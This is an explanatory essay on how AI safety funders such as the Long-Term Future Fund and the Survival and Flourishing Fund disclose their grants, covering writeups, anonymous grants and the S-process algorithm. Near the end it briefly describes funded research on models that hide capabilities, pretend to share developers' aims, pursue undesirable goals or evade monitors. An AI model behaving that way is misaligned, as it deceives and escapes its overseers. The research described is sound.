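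The 15 entries still give reasons, but many of these rely on another person's judgement or on an earlier report. Vojtěch Kovařík, a mathematician who wanted to move into AI safety, received $43,000 for a year. Habryka wrote that a researcher at the institute where Kovařík had just interned thought he had done well, so it seemed good to let him try. For AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, Habryka noted that this was the fund's third grant and that the earlier reasoning mostly still applied. He had also contacted more past participants, whose replies he called quite positive. Referring to earlier reasoning saves work when it is easy to find, but a reader has to look up an old report to learn why the fund supports the programme at all.

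Some of the best explanation is in the comments. A reader asked why the fund made so few large, repeated grants and who was supposed to pay for medium-sized organisations. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy and SFF concentrated on larger organisations, which left small and early projects short of money. He wanted the fund to support a project until it had achieved enough for those larger funders to assess it. This strategy helps to explain most of the 15 entries, but none of them describes it. Another reader noticed that the post gave two different amounts for one grant. Habryka corrected the list, which now adds up to $468,000, but the stated total is still $471,000.

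The longer explanations had not appeared by the next round. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report *April 2020* (2020), Habryka blamed the pandemic and acknowledged that his new entries were also less detailed. He had also decided to spend less time on the fund because he was less excited about what it could add. Since he had written most of the long entries in 2019, the fund's openness had depended heavily on one part-time manager.

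The fund received three times as many applications for its November 2020 round as for the previous one. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, Habryka announced ten grants from that round worth up to $355,000, and a further one of up to $150,000 outside the normal cycle. Reports dated May and December 2021 followed. Some grants from these years had no public writeup. The fund supported Turner again in 2020, 2021 and 2022, for example, but Habryka later confirmed that only Turner's 2019 grant had one.

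### Sixteen months in one report

The next report, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), covers January 2022 to April 2023, when the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million. It gives the fund's reserves as of 3 July 2023, so the earliest grants had gone unreported for about a year and a half. A rise in applications may have caused the delay, though Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, did not present her figures as an explanation. The fund received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Managers probably had less time to write reports because applicants were waiting for decisions.

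Only 15 grants received a longer writeup, usually from the manager who had evaluated the grant. The fund had not yet paid three of these, so the writeups cover 12 of the 327 paid grants, or just under 4 per cent. Bergal and her colleagues did not say how they chose these grants. Most of the others are listed in a table with a short purpose, an amount and a month.

Some of the few selected write-ups are frank. Habryka explained a $220,000 grant for another year of Turner's research and also covered the earlier grants. He still disagreed with the directions Turner chose, but now thought these were probably among the fund's best grants in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from approaches he considered fruitless. Habryka argued that funders should be especially keen to reward work that shows they were at least partly wrong. He regretted not having the space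 or time to explain how the research had changed his mind, which is what a sceptical reader would most want to know.

Few grant rationales let a reader reconstruct an amount, but he did explain how he calculated stipends. He started from what the person could earn in industry and took off 30 per cent, to avoid both losing talented people and attracting those who only wanted easy money. He thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40 per cent more than employees, to cover insurance, taxes and administration. Someone who could earn $200,000 in industry would start at $140,000 and, if self-employed, receive $168,000 to $196,000. Applied to Turner's $220,000, the two rules together would imply an industry salary of roughly $225,000 to $260,000.

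Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, had doubts about funding a $72,827 workshop in Japan that Conjecture, an AI safety company, wanted to organise. He had reservations about the company's leadership. He also suspected that Conjecture might have paid for the workshop itself and would now spend its own money on something less useful. He roughly estimated that these concerns made the grant a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, but still thought it worth making. The estimate lets readers see how much his doubts weakened the case for the grant, even if they dispute the figure.

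The delay also affected the reasoning in the reports. When a manager writes a single account a year after the decision, readers can't separate the original case from hindsight, and have to trust that he remembers his reasons correctly. Linchuan Zhang avoided this problem by dating his notes in the entry on Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. He had recommended $200,000 for its three founders, mainly as an investment in good engineers and a cohesive team, and felt shaky about it. In March 2022 he felt really good about the grant. By June 2023 he was more confused, partly because charitable money had become scarcer and $200,000 could have done more elsewhere.

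The writeups and the table sometimes differ. Zhang describes a $71,000 grant to Solomon Sia to consult experts and recommend changes to the US rules on prediction markets. The table lists $138,000 for lobbying the regulator and legalising such markets. Bergal's writeup gives $54,543 for a retreat for the winners of an alignment contest, but the table and the list of highlights give $72,000. The fund may have changed the budgets after approval, but without an explanation outsiders can't tell which amounts it paid.

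Bergal, the fund's chair, also said that she worked for Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the fund's money in 2022. The fund was trying to become more independent of Open Philanthropy. Her employment there matters to small donors who give to the LTFF because they want a second opinion, besides Open Philanthropy's, on what deserves support.

### The report on 2023 and 2024

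Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported on the 11 months from May 1 2023 to March 31 2024, when the fund paid out 141 grants worth $5.36 million. The report appeared in late May 2024 at the earliest, about a year after the oldest grants, because Zhang mentions the recent excitement over Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration that Anthropic released at that time.

| Grants made | Report published | Grants paid | Reasons given |
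|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | April 2019 | 21, worth $875,150 | For every grant, at very different lengths |
| August 2019 | By early October 2019 | 13, worth $415,697 | For every grant, at different lengths |
| November 2019 | January 2020 | 15, worth $471,000 as stated | For every grant, briefly |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | July 2023 or later | 327, worth $12.16 million | In 15 writeups, three of them for grants not yet paid |
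| May 2023 to March 2024 | Late May 2024 or later | 141, worth $5.36 million | In seven writeups |

The fund published writeups for seven of the 141 grants, or 5 per cent. Those seven grants total about $360,000, less than 7 per cent of the money. This time the fund explained how it chose them. Zhang picked grants that the managers found interesting and that covered a wide range of the fund's work, and he warned in a footnote that they were probably not typical. He wrote all seven writeups himself, and each grant's main investigator reviewed the text. As at Open Philanthropy after 2016, the person who described a grant publicly was often not the person who had argued for it.

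Writing from outside may have made it easier to report disagreement. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that maintains websites for people interested in AI safety, received $99,330. The grant's main investigator strongly supported it, but two other managers who examined it in detail were not convinced it was good enough. They worried that the group was attempting too many projects, and that newcomers might think less of the field if these websites were their first contact with it. The managers voted, and the grant passed. Zhang explained that the fund leans towards a grant when one manager is very excited and the others are neutral, because it expects most of its impact to come from a few great successes and thinks consensus tends to select safe projects.

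Under that policy, a grant in the table may have had one enthusiast and several colleagues who didn't object strongly enough to stop it. Readers would not have been able to see this if the biggest enthusiast had written each entry, as was the practice in 2019.

The fund had supported independent researchers who used sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking down a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Zhang thought this work and similar research at Anthropic were among the most meaningful advances of 2023. He reported that a senior researcher who saw a draft strongly objected that only Anthropic's version had given others enough evidence to build on. Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelming, and admitted that he lacked the expertise to judge. When a commenter asked whether the critic worked for Anthropic, Zhang said no but would not identify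 the person further.

Both reports include acceptance rates, which cannot be calculated from a list of grants, and the rate roughly halved between the two periods. In the first period, the fund accepted 37.4 per cent of all applications, or 50 per cent excluding desk rejections (applications that managers turn down without a full evaluation). In the second, it accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3 per cent, and 23.7 per cent excluding desk rejections.

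More applicants do not seem to be the explanation, since the fund made 75 decisions a month (825 in 11 months), fewer than the 90 applications a month it received in early 2023. The average grant stayed about the same size, at about $37,000 in the first period and $38,000 in the second, but the number of grants fell from about 20 a month to 13. The managers had raised their funding bar, the standard a project has to meet, at the end of 2022, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX removed a large source of donations. They raised it several more times when the fund ran short of money. Bergal calculated that the mid-2023 bar would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants made earlier in 2022. By the time of the second report, after donors had used up a matching offer from Open Philanthropy, the bar was back to about where it had been in early 2023. It was highest in September 2023,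 so a proposal rejected then might have succeeded a year earlier or later.

### Recipients the public cannot identify

Recipients could ask the fund to leave their grant out of the report or to list it without their name. In the first report, 52 grantees chose to be left out. Their grants totaled $1.41 million, roughly a tenth of both the amount recommended and the amount paid. The table has about 260 rows, and about 70 of them, worth some $2 million, list the recipient only as "Anonymous". Adding the 52 to the rows gives a little over 310, which is close enough to the official total of 327 to suggest that the total includes them, though the numbers do not match exactly. If it does, the public cannot identify the recipients of more than a third of the grants.

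In the second report, Zhang and colleagues left out 13 grantees, who had received $529,819, and withheld the names of another 25, who had received $790,251. The counts fit better than in the first report. The table rows, the seven highlighted grants and the 13 omissions come to about 141, so the total very probably includes all of them. The 38 recipients the public cannot identify make up about 27 per cent of that total. Their share of the money is harder to calculate precisely, because the 25 anonymous entries add up to about $1 million, not $790,251, and one of them dates from April 2024, a month after the period ends. The largest grant in the report, $275,000 for a platform for research on the inner workings of language models, went to one of the unnamed recipients.

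Fund managers discussed the reasons for privacy in the comments on the first report. They suspected that some people, especially early in their careers, did not want a small grant to tie them publicly to effective altruism. A minority worked on information that could be dangerous if it spread. One manager observed that nearly all the recipients already belonged to the movement or were close to it, so they mostly wanted to keep outsiders from learning of the connection. He had mixed feelings about this.

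He also suggested letting donors reserve their gifts for public grants. A reader objected that this would change nothing as long as the fund had enough unreserved money to cover the private ones. The manager replied that if, for example, 10 per cent of grants were private and donors reserved 80 per cent of their money for public ones, the private grants would take up half of the remaining 20 per cent. Donors who had not reserved their gifts might dislike that and start to do so. The reader is right while few donors care, but the option would begin to matter well before every donor used it.

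By the second report, Zhang had become slightly more opposed to anonymous grants, because he thought some recipients asked for anonymity merely to avoid annoyance. At least one colleague disagreed. Zhang still gave detailed reasons for an anonymous grant in one of his seven writeups, which covers $17,000 for a researcher studying the security of new biotechnology. He wrote that two outside advisers had supported the project, that the applicant had an unusual combination of skills, and that he had relied on the advisers more than he would have liked. He also thought that doing such research well carried significant risks. Readers can assess much of that argument without knowing who received the money, but they can't check for personal ties.

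### Fictional grants near the bar

The second report's table includes 11 grants from April 2024 and describes the purpose of each in a sentence or two, mostly taken from the application. The fund also kept an online grants database, but its entries are only listings. No later payout report is known, and EA Funds did not promise one when it announced in 2026 that the fund would close.

Instead, the managers had begun to describe hypothetical grants. In August 2023 they published examples of what they would fund at different six-month budgets, with a higher bar for smaller budgets. They noted on one biosecurity example that some managers and advisers would fund no biosecurity at all if they had only $100,000 to spend. In November 2023 they described hypothetical projects that they had narrowly rejected. In a later post, the fund described nine projects based on applications that it had narrowly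 accepted or rejected in the previous six months, with the details changed to protect the applicants.

One of the nine is a request for $65,000 to build a test of whether language models pursue goals of their own. Three people would work on it for three months each, at about $7,200 per person per month. They would put models in simulated environments and change the conditions to see whether the behaviour persists. The team has published in peer-reviewed venues and contributed more than 25,000 test cases to public benchmarks.

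Suppose a donor has $65,000 and wants to know what the fund would do with it. The list of funded grants includes $121,575 for Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. The manager who investigated that grant thought that even Miles's less successful projects were significantly more valuable than the fund's marginal grants, those that only just pass the bar. The fund would almost certainly have supported Miles without her money, which would instead let it go slightly further down its ranking, to something like the $65,000 test. She has a reason to give if she thinks that test is worth $65,000. If only the videos impress her, she might do better to support Miles directly.

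She can't learn this from a list of funded grants, because it doesn't show which recipients would have been the first to lose their money or which projects were next in line for funding. Even a full set of rationales would describe only the projects above the bar. Zhang recommended the November 2023 post to donors for this reason. The bar had since fallen, so he told them to read the post's narrowly rejected projects as ones the fund would now narrowly accept.

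The examples are much less useful for judging the managers. The later post does not state which of the nine projects the fund accepted. A reader complained about this in the comments and asked whether a rejected project would have passed with a budget 10 to 25 per cent smaller, which applicants would badly want to know. Each description lists the applicant's plans and achievements but hardly any weaknesses, so readers can't tell why the $65,000 test was borderline when other research on language models passed easily. Because the projects are fictional, nobody can check later whether the test worked. The post also includes an appeal for donations, which created an incentive to choose near misses that look attractive.

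## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: publishing a procedure instead of reasons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) never built up a backlog like the LTFF's, because it does not try to explain individual grants. After each round it publishes a table of recommended amounts and a description of the S-process, the procedure that produced them. Most amounts are given to the nearest thousand dollars, but readers who don't know how the procedure works can easily misread them.

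### How the S-process works

"S-process" is short for "Simulation Process". The recommenders and the funder enter their judgements as numbers, and software works out who would receive what if the funder relied more on one recommender and less on another. A round goes roughly like this:

1. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses people called Speculators, who read applications as they arrive and approve some of them for a speculation grant. This is a quick grant that SFF counts against any later recommendation, and it guarantees the application a place in the round.
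2. The recommenders skim every application that has a speculation grant and choose some to evaluate properly.
3. For each of these, a recommender draws a marginal utility function, a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. It usually slopes down, since a group's first $100,000 may keep it open while its tenth pays for something less urgent.
4. The recommenders discuss the applications and change their curves as they learn from each other.
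5. Tallinn draws curves of the same kind for the recommenders, to show how much he values letting each of them allocate another dollar.
6. An algorithm goes round the recommenders in turn, a method that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described for an earlier round. At each turn, the next sum goes to whichever application that recommender's curves value most, given what it has already received.
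7. Tallinn can make some final adjustments to the amounts.

Tallinn can therefore use a dozen people's research without promising any of them a fixed budget. A recommender in the 2026 round who goes by Zach explained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that recommenders compete to convince the funder and learn only at the end how much money their curves will direct.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process to favour applications that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. The LTFF's managers voted under a similar policy. Since 2024, SFF has also included a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant whose curves are the average of everyone's. This moves some of the money back towards applications with broad support.

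### Two recommenders and $200,000

Suppose X, Y and Z apply to a funder that has $200,000 to give and trusts two recommenders, A and B, equally. The algorithm hands out $50,000 at a time. The numbers show how much each recommender values each successive $50,000 for an applicant, whoever directs the money there.

| Recommender and applicant | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 | Third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
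| A on X | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| A on Y | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| A on Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B on X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B on Y | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| B on Z | 9 | 6 | 3 |

A goes first and gives $50,000 to X, which A values at 10. B gives $50,000 to Z, which B values at 9. On A's second turn, A values another $50,000 for X at 8 and a first $50,000 for Y at 7, so A gives to X again. On B's second turn, B values a first $50,000 for Y at 8 and another $50,000 for Z at 6, so B gives the last $50,000 to Y. X ends up with $100,000, and Y and Z with $50,000 each.

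Now suppose the funder averages the two sets of numbers before allocating any money. The first $50,000 is worth 5 for X, 7.5 for Y and 4.5 for Z, so it goes to Y. A second $50,000 for Y has an average value of 5.5, which is still higher than X's 5, so Y gets that too. The third $50,000 goes to X at 5. The fourth goes to Z at 4.5, because a second $50,000 for X is worth only 4. Y ends up with $100,000, and X and Z with $50,000 each.

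Finally, suppose the funder trusts A three times as much as B and lets A direct $150,000. A gives $100,000 to X and then $50,000 to Y, because A rates the first $50,000 for Y (7) above a third $50,000 for X (6). B has only one turn and gives $50,000 to Z.

| Method | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B take equal turns | $100,000 from A | $50,000 from B | $50,000 from B |
| A directs three times as much as B | $100,000 from A | $50,000 from A | $50,000 from B |
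| The funder averages the values first | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

When recommenders A and B take equal turns, X gets the most money even though B thinks it worthless, and Y gets half as much even though both recommenders like it. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell which of the two had broad support. They also could not tell how much the funder trusts A and B, because the totals stay the same when that trust changes.

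Even a split by recommender can be misread. With equal turns, A directs nothing to Y despite valuing it at 7, because A's money runs out on X. A zero in such a table can mean that a recommender disliked an applicant, or only that someone else funded the applicant first.

### Reading the 2025 table

SFF breaks down its published amounts by track (a group of recommenders), not by individual recommender. The Main Track has the broadest remit. The Freedom Track looks for ways to prevent concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track looks for ways to use AI to empower disadvantaged people. The 2024 figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

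| Source of the recommendation | Recommended in 2024 | Estimate for 2025 | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track, six recommenders | $11.78 million | $6 million to $12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track, three recommenders | $3.29 million | $2 million to $4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track, three recommenders | $2.26 million | $2 million to $4 million | $1.80 million |
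| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $1.69 million | No separate estimate | $3.58 million |
| Total | $19.01 million | $10 million to $20 million | $34.33 million |

The Freedom Track directed more than four times as much as in 2024. It directed about $4.7 million per recommender, compared with $2.5 million in the Main Track and $0.6 million in the Fairness Track. Tallinn's curves determine how much each recommender directs, so these figures are probably the best public evidence of whom he trusted. His final adjustments may have changed the figures, but SFF does not say by how much.

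They are poor evidence that he cares more about freedom than fairness. Applicants could flag their work as relevant to freedom, fairness or both, and those who flagged freedom, with or without fairness, received $11.82 million from all sources. The Freedom Track must therefore have directed at least $2.17 million to work that applicants had not flagged as relevant to freedom. SFF acknowledged that recommenders had crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that the tracks had become less meaningful.

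Several explanations fit the row for MIRI, whose research Open Philanthropy had doubted in 2016. The Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 for it, the Main Track $46,000, and the Fairness Track and the Synthetic Mean Recommender nothing. The Main Track's recommenders may have had a low opinion of MIRI, or they may have liked it but spent their money elsewhere because the Freedom Track was already funding it, as A did with Y. Or some of them may have recused themselves, since Nate Soares, one of the six, is MIRI's president.

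In 2024 MIRI had received only $54,000, all of it from the Freedom Track. Two of that track's three recommenders, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, served in both years, so new recommenders probably don't fully explain the thirtyfold increase. MIRI's plans may have changed, or Tallinn may have trusted the same people with much more money. A one-paragraph grant rationale would probably have explained the increase.

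The row for FAR.AI, which Coefficient Giving also funded in 2025, is quite different. The Synthetic Mean Recommender directed $676,000 to it, while the three tracks together directed only $243,000. This pattern would be expected when many recommenders value an applicant but few put it first, like Y in the averaged example. It is only a clue, because one very steep curve can also raise an average.

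SFF marks some disagreement with asterisks. One asterisk means that a recommender wished to publicly disendorse a recommendation, and two mean that at least two recommenders did. In 2025, Zig Zag Technology had one asterisk for its $30,000, and Ovelle Bio had two for its $667,000. SFF does not name the objectors or give their reasons, so readers cannot tell whether they thought Ovelle Bio was ineffective, harmful or overpriced.

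The estimates are a weak guide for applicants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, no round from 2019 to 2024 fell below its estimate, and every round from the second half of 2022 exceeded it. The late 2023 total exceeded its estimate only because it included $9.62 million from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. For 2026, SFF again estimated $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom Track, although the track had just exceeded that range by about $10 million.

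### Early grants and conditional money

A row's total can combine money the recipient already has with money it may never receive. Most of the money it already has comes from speculation grants. If the later recommendation is larger than the speculation grant, SFF deducts the grant from it. If the recommendation is smaller, the recipient keeps the speculation grant and gets nothing more. The Secure AI Project, for example, had a speculation grant of $520,000, and the 2025 round recommended $383,000.

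Such cases are useful because they show two separate judgements of the same project. The widest gap in 2024 was for a laboratory at the Australian National University that studies machine intelligence and normative theory. It received $480,000 early, and the recommenders later recommended $32,000. Where early grants exceeded the later recommendations, the differences totalled $0.85 million in 2024 and $0.59 million in 2025. SFF does not explain the gaps or say which Speculator approved each grant, and Speculators can remain anonymous.

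The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reports that over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. Recommenders can add an application that lacks one, but they rarely do. The 2025 round considered about 120 proposals, according to an SFF organiser who replied to Zach. The final table has 88 entries, so roughly three-quarters of the proposals that reached the recommenders received something. Speculators probably do much of the selection before that stage, but SFF does not report in its announcements how many requests they turned down.

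The conditional money consists of matching pledges like METR's, which SFF introduced in 2025. The applicant chooses how much Tallinn pays for each outside dollar, from $0.25 to $4, up to the pledge's limit. Pledges made up $9.71 million of the $34.33 million, or 28 per cent. SFF counts them in full in the total it expects the round to distribute, which assumes that every recipient finds enough other donors.

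The amount an organization must raise to claim its whole pledge depends on the matching rate. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose $0.25 for each dollar raised, so it had to raise $2,784,000 to claim $696,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose $3 and needed to raise only $90,000 to claim $270,000. MIRI's $1,607,000 recommendation consisted of a $215,000 speculation grant and a $1,392,000 pledge at one to one, so most of it depended on MIRI raising another $1,392,000 by the end of 2025.

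Tallinn seems to have been referring to these pledges when he described an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". The algorithm also gave applicants who accepted a pledge a boost, which took account of the good that the outside money would do. The boost makes the amounts harder to interpret. Part of the $1,561,000 for MIRI may come from it, so the Freedom Track's recommenders may have valued MIRI somewhat less than that figure suggests.

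Some grants bypass the S-process. In 2024 SFF set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without taking applications. SFF announced the committee without naming its members or stating its budget. Tallinn can also fund projects that the S-process did not endorse.

### What SFF keeps private

The reasons for SFF's recommendations are written down. A member of SFF's team said in a comment on Habryka's launch post *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that every evaluation requires a curve and some kind of note. In 2026 the software also suggested improvements to the notes, using a checklist of seven features that had made earlier ones useful. SFF tells applicants that it may show their applications to evaluators and other funders, but that it will not share its evaluations further without their permission.

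The Survival and Flourishing Fund also does not publish the curves, either the recommenders' or Tallinn's. The closest substitute is its list of further funding opportunities, which it produced by simulating the 2025 round with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. METR would have received $220,000 of the extra $5 million, or $1,210,000 of the extra $15 million. MIRI would have received $30,000 or $160,000. MIRI did much better than METR in the actual round, but after those grants the recommenders saw much more value in giving additional money to METR.

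A donor deciding between the two could learn more from these figures than from the main table. The list also includes a few near misses, such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, which was not among the 2025 recommendations but would have received $360,000 of the first extra $5 million. Most other unsuccessful applicants remain unknown. The simulation of the larger sum is less reliable, because Tallinn had defined his curves only for the first $5 million and SFF had to extrapolate the rest.

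SFF also leaves some of its recommenders unnamed, though fewer in 2025 than in 2024, when it named only six of twelve. The Freedom Track directed almost $14 million in 2025, and its third member was anonymous. Readers can therefore check only the named recommenders for ties to the organisations they supported.

Publishing the curves would not necessarily reveal what the recommenders thought. Zach described an experienced colleague whose curves at first gave no value to funding beyond $1.7 million for any applicant. The colleague changed some of them after Zach disagreed. Another recommender in the round commented that he might be that colleague, and that the figure made more sense in context. Zach also suspected that several recommenders had left the settings for matching pledges at their defaults. If he is right, some published amounts partly reflect the software's default settings.

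### Recommenders who explain themselves

SFF lets recommenders decide whether to publish their reasons. They may share early or final versions of their own curves and notes if they protect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues. They may do so even if the material would make it somewhat easier to work out what a colleague had entered.

Mowshowitz has used this freedom more than once. He first served in the second half of 2021, when SFF distributed about $9.6 million, and described the experience in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*. The post covers the process in general, then the specifics, and includes his disagreements with effective altruism, the movement to which many applicants had ties. He judged the movement by what its extremely difficult tasks would require, and thought it compared well with what most people do. He said he was sharing his thoughts,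 not trying to justify every concern.

An essay like this shows applicants and donors the standard that one recommender applied, which a table cannot do. An applicant that relied on its good standing in the movement could learn that this might not impress Mowshowitz. After his next two rounds, he wrote guides for donors that assess particular organisations.

He describes the 2026 round, his fourth, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications. He has consistently spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time, although he already knew many of the applicants. He wrote that nobody could keep so many applications in mind at once and that the process "was clearly breaking down". He would also have been happy to see his choices receive vastly more money than the round had, so a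 modest amount for one of them in the eventual table may mean only that the budget was small.

He also said that the curves require a recommender to compress many conflicting considerations into a single value for the next dollar, and that he did not know how to avoid this without making the process even more complex. Two recommenders could thus draw the same curve for different reasons, and a reader could not tell this from the curves.

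Readers cannot match what Mowshowitz writes to SFF's amounts, because the Freedom column combines his recommendations with those of Watson and an anonymous colleague. If he praises an organisation that received $500,000 from the track, he may have directed anywhere from none to all of that money.

Zach wrote mostly about the process and little about particular grants. He said that he had not read any application in full and that recommenders often relied on AI summaries. The organiser who replied pointed out that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and skim the rest, and that they divided up the work. The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that some grant amounts were based on a fairly quick look. Zach still guessed that SFF's grants achieved more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. Mowshowitz thought Zach's specific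 criticisms were valid but took a more positive view overall.

Few foundations let evaluators criticise them publicly during a round, but SFF's openness had limits. Another recommender agreed to wait before discussing his greatest concern. He wrote beneath Zach's essay that SFF had suggested the delay because it was due to settle its policy on the matter in September.

### Tallinn's annual overviews

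Tallinn reports on all his giving, including money that does not go through SFF. Under his pledge for 2020 to 2024, he promised to give 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, in 2024. That price was $2,100, so the promise came to $42 million. Tallinn (2025) reported $51 million in endpoint grants, 21 per cent more than he had promised.

The commitment is unusually precise for a private donor's promise, because anyone can check it against the price of ether. But it covers only the amount, so Tallinn could have met it with grants that achieved nothing. His post about 2024 gives totals but doesn't discuss what the grants accomplished or which of them he would not make again.

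The overview is also hard to reconcile with SFF's announcements. SFF's two rounds in 2024, one of them for hardware that could help enforce rules on AI, came to about $24 million. The other $27 million did not necessarily go through different channels, because SFF reports money by round while Tallinn reports it by year, and he doesn't specify in his post which rounds the total includes.

As with the LTFF's reports, some of the explanation is in the comments. A reader asked why a European donor spent so much in the United States. Tallinn replied that it was partly because of where the opportunities were and partly habit. When he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, apart from some people in Oxford. Another reader asked whether he planned to spend his fortune before advanced AI arrived. Tallinn said he did not, because he was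 very unsure when that would be. He also said it was not obvious to him what to buy, even if money were to stop mattering in two years.

The pledge ended with 2024, so readers have no promised amount to compare with later totals. Tallinn said he would keep giving and had pledged at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round, which recommended more than three times that amount. No overview of 2025 is known. SFF planned to announce its 2026 Main Round recommendations in September and its themed-round recommendations by the end of November, but no results were known by 7 October 2026.

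### Lightcone Commons

Habryka, who had worked with SFF to build the S-process, said in the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he wanted a system that required less trust and did not depend on donors building their own foundations. Lightcone Commons, which he launched in 2026, applies the same basic process to many funders at once. Its first recommendations are due around 23 October 2026, so it has no results yet.

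Each funder ranks projects, evaluators or both by priority. If two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose two funders have equal budgets, and one would give a project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 equally and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000, so the first gives $50,000 in total and the second gives $100,000.

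The first round combines money from all three funders whose disclosures differ so much. Tallinn has offered $10 million if others provide the same amount. Moskovitz plans to contribute about $5 million and the LTFF about $2 million. Two anonymous donors have promised at least $5 million between them. Habryka expects the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million.

He has dropped several features that make SFF's tables hard to read. Lightcone Commons has no tracks, its algorithm gives matching pledges no special treatment, and applicants do not need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms. Evaluators can also ignore applications outside their expertise, which should leave them more time for the rest.

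Evaluators also have a stronger incentive to write down their reasons. They normally earn 2 per cent of the money that follows their recommendations. Funders are more likely to trust someone who explains a ranking, so a good explanation can increase an evaluator's influence and income. This payment system also rewards evaluators for being persuasive, not necessarily for being right. Other evaluators can challenge their reasoning, and Habryka encourages recorded debates between them.

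Most of the public will not see this material. Habryka has invited donors who give away at least $100,000 a year to join, and they can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing any money. Someone who gave $100 to the LTFF cannot read them, even though the fund participates. Evaluators choose who can read their explanations. The widest setting includes every funder, evaluator, grantor and observer, but not the applicants.

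## Requests for proposals as statements of priorities

A funder can keep its evaluations private, but it has to tell potential applicants what it wants. It writes a request for proposals (RFP) before it knows who will apply, so it is less likely to be defending a choice it has already made than when it writes a grant rationale. However, a funder can praise twenty topics in an RFP without deciding which it would drop if money ran short.

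Readers can often learn more from a call's exclusions than from its list of topics. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), for example, advertised a Coefficient Giving call worth $10 million to $30 million on health in an era of transformative AI. The funder wanted research, policy work and fieldbuilding to make sure that advances in AI improve health, especially in poorer countries. It did not want new AI tools for specific health outcomes. Eligibility rules can also exclude good projects. SFF, for instance, does not recommend grants to independent researchers without a fiscal sponsor. Outsiders can compare a call's selection criteria, budget and deadline with the grants that follow.

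### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited technical AI safety research in 21 areas. The funder expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could fund anything from computing costs to a new research organisation. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest.

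Open Philanthropy put a star on its favourite areas and a dagger on those where it would set a high bar. It encouraged anyone choosing between areas to avoid those marked with a dagger.

| Group of research areas | Starred | Unmarked | Dagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims | 2 | 3 | 0 |
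| Model transparency, which uses a model's internal workings to predict or change its behaviour | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles, which looks for theories that predict behaviour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 3 |

The stars suggest that Open Philanthropy cared most about adversarial work, although transparency has the most topics, with seven of the 21.

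Neither count shows what Open Philanthropy thought most important for safety. It warned that the list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew well. It also said that it wanted some safety techniques that would keep working on AI far more capable than people, doubted that existing ones would, and thought the problem needed fundamental research. Yet one of its three daggers marks entirely new approaches to aligning such systems. Open Philanthropy did not explain that dagger in the main document. It may have expected few good proposals or found them hard to judge. Either would be consistent with thinking the problem extremely important.

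Open Philanthropy's separate guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), lists most of the exclusions as eligibility criteria for each area. In one starred area, jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, researchers look for inputs that make a model break its developers' rules. Proposals in this area had to concern cases in which the model competently pursues an undesirable goal. Hallucinations and honest mistakes did not count, because Open Philanthropy expected developers to fix them as they made models more capable.

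Another starred area covered new ways to prevent a model's worst behaviour. Projects had to improve a single model, which excluded systems where a second model monitors the first. Open Philanthropy argued that the monitor would have its own defects and that people or models might learn to evade it. It still hoped to fund some monitoring work under a different area, control evaluations, in which one team tries to make AI systems sabotage a task and another tries to stop them.

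Readers can dispute these reasons. For example, a researcher who thinks incompetent AI systems could also cause disasters can see which assumption to challenge. Few of the short grant pages from the same period gave readers as much to dispute.

The detail also influences what people propose. Larchfield Lab, the imaginary group from the first section, is building a test to detect when a language model is hiding what it can do. In the nearest area of the call, which is unmarked, Open Philanthropy wanted tests of whether a model is *able* to hide dangerous behaviour, whether or not it does. Larchfield's $180,000 budget would fit easily, but the lab would have to redesign the test or argue that detection matters as well.

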